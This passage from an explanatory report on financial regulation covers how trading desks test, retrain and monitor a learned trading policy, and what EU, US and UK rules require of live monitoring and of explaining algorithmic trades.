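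Before the invented agent resumes, the desk should confirm the cause and replay the faulty period with the repaired software. It should also check the position in the agent's state against the broker's record. If the policy has a memory, the desk needs to rebuild it from correct data, because observations from before the stop may be out of date or wrong. The monitors should exclude the stopped period, or they may count an hour without trades as a rise in the hold rate. The agent can then restart with a smaller position limit.

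### Checking a retrained version

A retrained policy needs tests of its own, since it may fix the known problem and introduce others.

The first test is to run the old and new versions on the same recorded states with the same random draws, using days that neither version saw in training. For 25 days of the invented agent's decisions, the result might be:

| Type of minute | Decisions | Different actions | Share |
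| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet | 6,500 | 130 | 2% |
| Busy | 3,250 | 455 | 14% |
| All | 9,750 | 585 | 6% |

Overall, 6% of decisions changed, but the share was much larger in busy minutes, and the developer should be able to explain why. The developer can also retrain the old version on its original data with a new random seed. If that alone changes 5% of decisions, much of the 6% difference may come from chance in training rather than from the newer data.

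The recorded states include the positions the old version chose, so if the new version holds shares longer, it will reach states that are rare in the record. The tester can run both versions three times on the market data from each recorded state, with the agent's position set to long, flat and short, and then let the new version trade whole days in a simulator. The new version also has to meet the behavioural specification. The PRA expects people who didn't develop the algorithm to do the testing.

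The next step is to paper trade the new version for a few days to check that it works with the live data and software and that its hold rate is as expected.

The new version then trades real money in small amounts. RTS 6 requires firms to set limits before deployment on an algorithm's positions, its orders, and the number of instruments and venues it trades. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covers ten firms that trade their own money, found that they generally introduced algorithms slowly and in phases. It describes small pilot trades, which staff examine closely, as good practice.

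The invented agent could start with orders of 100 shares instead of 1,000. The desk would compare its fills, trading costs and hold rate with those expected from the earlier tests. The desk can learn little from 100-share orders about the price impact of larger ones, so it should increase the size in steps and check the costs again at each step.

### How small updates add up

Comparing each new version only with the one before can hide a large change. Suppose a desk makes 20 small updates, each of which independently changes 2% of decisions, and no later update reverses a change. The share of decisions that still match the approved version is

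0.98²⁰ = 67%

so about a third now differ, although no single comparison showed more than 2%.

The figure depends on how the changes overlap. If every update changes a different set of decisions, 40% of decisions differ from the original policy's after 20 updates. The share is lower if later updates can reverse earlier changes. For example, it is about 30% if an update that alters an already changed decision restores the original action half the time.

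ESMA warns about this risk twice in its 2026 briefing, once for algorithms in general and once for AI. Small recalibrations can accumulate into a *material change* in a model's output that nobody has tested. It defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance, and advises firms to consider retesting after changes to:

- the logic that decides price, timing or quantity
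- how the algorithm executes orders, such as the order types it uses
- the instruments, asset classes or venues it trades
- risk controls, including alert triggers and the logic of the kill function
- outside dependencies, such as data feeds
- learned components, through retraining or other modification

Retraining is on the list even if it changes few decisions. A frozen policy may also need retesting, for instance when the firm changes its data supplier. But ESMA doesn't say how many decisions must change before a series of recalibrations counts as material, so each firm has to set its own threshold.

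A desk can apply such a threshold by comparing each version with the last fully tested one as well as with its predecessor. If the desk requires a full retest once more than 5% of decisions differ, the third update in the example would trigger one, because the total reaches 5.9%. The desk should use the same recorded states each time, because changing them could hide a change in the policy.

Firms may also have an incentive to classify updates as minor. The PRA says firms shouldn't split a significant change into smaller ones to avoid rigorous tests. The FCA found that some firms review past changes for any they should have classified as material, which could catch changes split in this way.

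### Policies that keep learning

A policy that learns continuously has no natural point at which to test a new version. If the invented agent updated its parameters after every decision, it would have 390 new versions a day. Even if each day's updates changed only 0.1% of decisions, under the same assumptions more than 5% of decisions would differ from the approved version's after about ten weeks, and 22% after a year.

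One solution is to let a copy of the policy learn from live data without trading. Every few weeks, the desk tests the copy and then replaces the trading policy with it. The trading policy stays frozen between replacements, so it adapts to the market more slowly.

If the policy must keep learning, the desk can compare it every evening with the approved version on a fixed set of recorded states. An automatic rule can freeze the policy's parameters if more than, say, 5% of decisions differ. This limits gradual change but doesn't prevent a harmful change within a single day, so the desk still needs the live monitors and fixed order limits.

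Continuous learning also makes repairs harder. Suppose the clock runs an hour ahead for three days. Once the desk corrects it, a frozen policy responds as it did before the fault, but a learning policy has fitted its decisions to the wrong time and keeps what it learned. The desk has to restore the parameters saved before the fault, then either leave out the three days or rerun the learning with corrected data.

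## What regulators require of live monitoring

EU law requires trading firms to do some of this monitoring. The main rules are in RTS 6, which the European Commission adopted in 2016. They cover both hand-written and learned algorithms, though ESMA notes that neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the EU directive behind it, specifically addresses AI.

The rules apply whenever a computer sets any detail of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. According to ESMA, they still apply if a trader must approve each order before it is sent. They would therefore cover the hypothetical agent. They don't cover a model that is used only to identify opportunities for a trader, as long as no algorithm executes the trade.

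### The duties in RTS 6

RTS 6 specifies who has to do the monitoring and how quickly:

| Duty | Who does it | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watch all algorithmic trading for signs of disorder | The trader in charge, the risk management function or an independent risk control function | Whenever the firm is sending orders, with alerts within five seconds |
| Compare the firm's logs with the records of exchanges and brokers | The firm | In real time if the others supply their records in real time |
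| Search for market manipulation | An automated system and staff who report to compliance | Alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by its end if some of the work is manual |
| Review and validate the algorithms and their controls | Risk management, with checks by internal audit and approval by senior management | Every year |
| Keep a record of each order | Firms that trade at high frequency | For five years |

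An independent risk control function can be an outside company, but it can't report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions.

The five-second deadline runs from "the relevant event", which is easy to identify when an order breaches a limit, but a gradual change in behaviour has no single moment to count from. In the earlier example, CUSUM took five trading days to detect that the invented agent's hold rate had risen from 70% to 75%. A desk could count the five seconds from when the sum crosses its threshold, but RTS 6 doesn't require such a test.

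Monitoring alerts must help staff identify "unanticipated trading activities", so someone must first decide what activity to expect. A firm's development and testing methods must also ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". Neither provision requires the firm to write down the intended behaviour as a list of checkable statements. A firm could comply with a vague description of its intentions, but would then have trouble showing that an algorithm had departed from them.

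The record-keeping duties also leave gaps. High-frequency firms must record every order they submit, but a policy that decides not to trade submits no order. If the invented agent traded at high frequency, this duty would produce no record of the 273 minutes a day when it holds its position. The system for detecting manipulation must be able to replay orders and transactions, but this doesn't require rerunning the stored policy on its recorded states. A firm could meet every requirement in the table and still lack the states and action probabilities needed to explain a decision.

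As part of the annual review, the firm must test its systems at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. These tests check whether the systems can handle the load, so they wouldn't have exposed the weakness in Lillo's market maker, which lost heavily when the order flow became one-sided. Before launch, however, another provision requires methods that ensure an algorithm works effectively in stressed markets.

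### How much staff have to understand

Compliance staff must understand, at least in general terms, how the firm's algorithms work and stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. Risk and compliance staff also need the skills to follow up on automatic alerts and the authority to challenge traders when an algorithm causes disorderly trading or raises suspicions of market abuse.

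The AFM argued in its 2023 study that a general understanding should include the basics of machine learning, such as what compliance staff should expect when a firm uses a neural network instead of a linear regression. The requirement is still modest. A compliance officer could know the invented agent's four inputs, how it was trained and why it usually keeps its position, without knowing why it stayed flat at 14:35 on a particular Tuesday.

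In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA argues that because compliance staff must understand the algorithms, these should be explainable, and the firm must be able to "adequately explain" how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. ESMA also asks national supervisors to check how firms account for AI in the annual review. It wants that review to state whether the firm complies with each article of RTS 6.

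ESMA doesn't specify which kind of explanation it means, so the step from "general understanding" to "explainable" is larger than it looks. A training-time explanation, such as a chart of the inputs that mattered most in the test record, describes how AI affects an algorithm's decisions in general, as does a distilled copy. A supervisor who asks about one trade needs a trading-time explanation, but ESMA's wording doesn't clearly require the firm to have one.

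The briefing isn't binding, and firms don't have to justify departing from it, but it can still influence what supervisors ask for. The AFM's *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), a notice of 1 April, calls on firms to build ESMA's expectations into their risk management. The AFM expects trading algorithms to be explainable and auditable, with clear lines of accountability, and not to "act unintentionally". It also said it would request validation reports from some investment firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026.

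The same notice shortens the annual review. Firms no longer have to include two articles of RTS 6, on business continuity and IT security, because a newer EU law on digital resilience covers those topics. One of these articles requires firms to plan how to shut an algorithm down and manage its remaining positions. That duty remains, but a supervisor who reads only the validation report may no longer see how the firm meets it.

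### Policies that a firm buys

A firm that buys or outsources an algorithm remains fully responsible for complying with RTS 6. ESMA expects the firm to understand and control how the algorithm is designed, tested and operated, and to have a contract that gives it enough information to prove compliance. The firm must also be able to monitor, suspend or stop the algorithm without the supplier's consent.

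If one company's algorithm generates an order and another company executes it, both companies are responsible. If an EU firm uses an algorithm from a non-EU supplier that isn't authorised as an investment firm in the EU, the EU firm bears all the responsibility.

Suppliers may not want to reveal a policy's parameters, but many of the checks described earlier, including replay, directional tests and SHAP, only require running the policy on chosen inputs and seeing what it does. A contract could therefore give the firm the right to query every version that has traded, for as long as the firm keeps the records. Without this right, the firm would have to rely on the supplier's account of an odd trade.

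### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, currently adds few requirements for trading policies. It prohibits systems with unacceptable risks and classes the rest as high, limited or minimal risk. According to ESMA, AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside the high-risk class, though the list of high-risk uses comes up for review every year.

A trading system can fall into the Act's limited-risk class if its makers intend it to interact directly with people, who must then receive certain information about it. An assistant that takes trading instructions from a broker's customers might be in this class. The invented agent interacts only with an exchange, so it would presumably count as minimal risk, for which the Act has no rules.

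### The United States

American rules focus on limiting orders. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 and later enforced against Knight Capital, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or whose price or size suggests an error. Brokers must also review these controls every year, and their chief executives must certify them. The rule doesn't require brokers to check why an algorithm sent an order, so a learned policy that traded badly within its limits could pass every control.

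FINRA, which oversees American brokers, published guidance on algorithmic trading in 2015. It recommends practices for developing, testing and supervising algorithms, and recommends that compliance staff communicate with the people who develop them. The last recommendation resembles the staffing duty in RTS 6 but is less specific about what compliance staff must know.

Banks have separate guidance on models. The Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends checking whether a model still performs as expected when markets or activities change, and having it challenged by independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

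The guidance treats explanation as optional. It suggests that, for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating their theory. A bank could therefore compare a learned hedger with the delta hedge without computing an attribution. The guidance is also unenforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law.

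The guidance may not cover learned trading policies. It defines a model as a complex method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", which clearly includes a price forecast but may not include a policy whose output is an order. It also excludes "agentic AI", without defining the term there, and a policy that trades by itself is arguably agentic. The guidance may therefore apply to a forecasting model with hand-written trading rules but not to a learned policy that does the same job, even though the learned policy is harder to check.

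### The United Kingdom

Britain retained RTS 6 after leaving the EU, so British firms have similar duties, but ESMA's briefing doesn't apply to them. In its 2025 review, the FCA examined how ten trading firms comply. The review added no requirements and didn't discuss AI or explanations.

The FCA's review found that many firms kept an inventory describing what each algorithm was intended to do, who owned it and who could operate it. The FCA called this good practice. Such an inventory is close to a behavioural specification, but it would be more useful for monitoring if the descriptions included numbers that could be checked against live data. The review doesn't discuss this.

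Compliance staff at some firms had strong technical knowledge and challenged developers on how an algorithm would behave, while staff at others knew too little to question its trading effectively. Some firms that used other companies' algorithms had a poor understanding of how they were developed and relied on the suppliers' simulations. Firms that lack this knowledge would find it hard to meet a duty to explain their algorithms, because their staff couldn't judge the explanations.

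The rules appear to have changed little by late 2026. In July, the FCA consulted on moving the EU-derived rules for trading venues into its own handbook. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* (2026) lists rules for transfer or removal, and RTS 6 isn't among them. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's chief executive told a parliamentary committee on 13 October that the regulator wasn't seeking new powers over AI for now.

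Six days later, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* says they include controls to ensure that firms can explain AI decisions. But this example concerns the duty to treat consumers well, so it isn't a rule about trading on an exchange. The FCA also said that firms' incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. This could matter more for trading, because a desk whose limits stopped a faulty policy before it did damage may have a near-miss to report. Its log of corrections would be the main evidence.

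The Bank of England is studying the risk that many AI agents will react to the same event in the same way, which no firm can assess alone. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's claim that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* reports that the Bank was working with other countries on simulations of trading agents, which could also be used to explore how to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

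Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, later warned that agents might drift from their original goals, and asked whether firms can "observe and contain" the resulting behaviour, Computer Weekly reports. In the same speech, she said that existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents, according to Banking Exchange. So far, this research and debate has added no monitoring duty for trading firms.

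British regulators may see little urgency because few firms let AI trade by itself. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026, 86% of 196 respondents used AI. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that its use in autonomous trading and execution was still limited.

### What evidence the rules call for

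A firm can show that its orders stayed within their limits without showing that its policy acted as intended. The rules ask for much more of the first kind of evidence than of the second:

| Source | Orders within limits | Policy acting as intended | Explanation of decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTS 6 (European Commission) | Required through order limits, live monitoring and comparison of records | Required in general terms, with no standard of proof | General understanding by compliance staff |
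| February 2026 briefing (ESMA), not binding | Detailed advice on limits | Retesting after material changes | Firm should be able to "adequately explain" the effect of AI |
| April 2026 priorities (AFM) | Limits expected before and after trades | Algorithms should not "act unintentionally" | Algorithms should be explainable |
| Market access rule (SEC) | Required | Not required | Not required |
| 2026 model guidance (Federal Reserve), not enforceable | Not its subject | Monitoring of performance against expectations | One option among several |
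| 2025 review (FCA), no new duties | Existing duty, which all ten firms met adequately before trades | Written description of intended behaviour is good practice | Not discussed |

None of these sources defines an adequate explanation of a trade. Suppose the invented agent sells 2,000 shares during a sudden fall in the price, reversing from long to short, and a supervisor asks why. The firm could give three answers:

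- "The model detected selling pressure."
- A SHAP chart that gives the buy signal 70% of the credit.
- A statement that the logged buy signal was −0.7, which matches the exchange's record, that the stored policy makes the same choice on replay, and that it would have stayed long if the signal had been above −0.2.

A firm could give the first answer just as easily if the real cause were a faulty clock. The second is more specific, but it depends on the background states and doesn't show what the agent would have done otherwise. A supervisor can check the third by running the stored policy a few times. ESMA's wording doesn't clearly rule out any of them, so a firm that has done no testing might submit a plausible explanation and claim to have complied.

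### Outcomes or explanations

The AFM found in 2022 that most of the high-frequency firms it studied weren't much concerned about explainability. The firms argued that supervisors should judge any algorithm by its orders, cancellations and trades, however it arrived at them. This view would spare the firms some work, but there are good reasons for it. An algorithm's actions affect other traders however it chose them. Supervisors can also check orders against exchanges' records, whereas an explanation comes from the firm under investigation. And a rule about conduct applies equally to hand-written and learned algorithms, so it doesn't become obsolete when the technology changes.

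The AFM accepts part of this argument. It writes that a model may be too complex to understand well enough to predict its trading, and that its output may then be the only way to judge it. It also quotes a 2020 paper in which Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey suggest that supervisors could focus less on how a model reaches its predictions and more on how it behaves under stress tests.

The AFM does not consider it enough to monitor conduct. Before an algorithm trades, firms must ensure that it behaves as intended, and later surveillance doesn't remove that responsibility. Bad outcomes can also happen too quickly to be a useful warning, as they did at Knight Capital. Live results don't show how a policy will act in conditions it hasn't traded in.

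A market maker that cancels most of its sell orders just after buying shares may be responding to a price change, or it may be spoofing. The AFM therefore expects a firm to explain an algorithm's behaviour when the algorithm seems to have caused disorder, so that someone can judge whether the trading was legitimate.

An explanation duty also has drawbacks. The AFM notes that more complex models may perform better but be harder to explain, so a strict duty could push firms towards trading policies that perform worse. A loose duty could reward firms for explanations that sound convincing, whether or not they are accurate. Attributions alone also wouldn't settle the spoofing case.

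The two approaches differ much less if an explanation has to make testable predictions. "The agent would have stayed long with a signal above −0.2" is a claim about the agent's output in a situation that didn't occur. The market maker's firm could claim that its policy cancels sell orders because the price has moved, and a supervisor could test this by holding the price still in a simulator. A rule requiring testable explanations would give supervisors more than a record of past orders. It would also address much of the firms' objection, because nobody would have to understand the policy's parameters.

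Such a rule would require firms to keep each version of a policy and the states it received. For a slow agent, these records take little storage. A lack of expertise may be a bigger obstacle. The AFM lists the risk that trading firms' investment in machine learning could leave supervisors, and the firms' own compliance staff, unable to challenge them. A supervisor could start by testing a few decisions from each firm, chosen at random after the firm has submitted its explanations.
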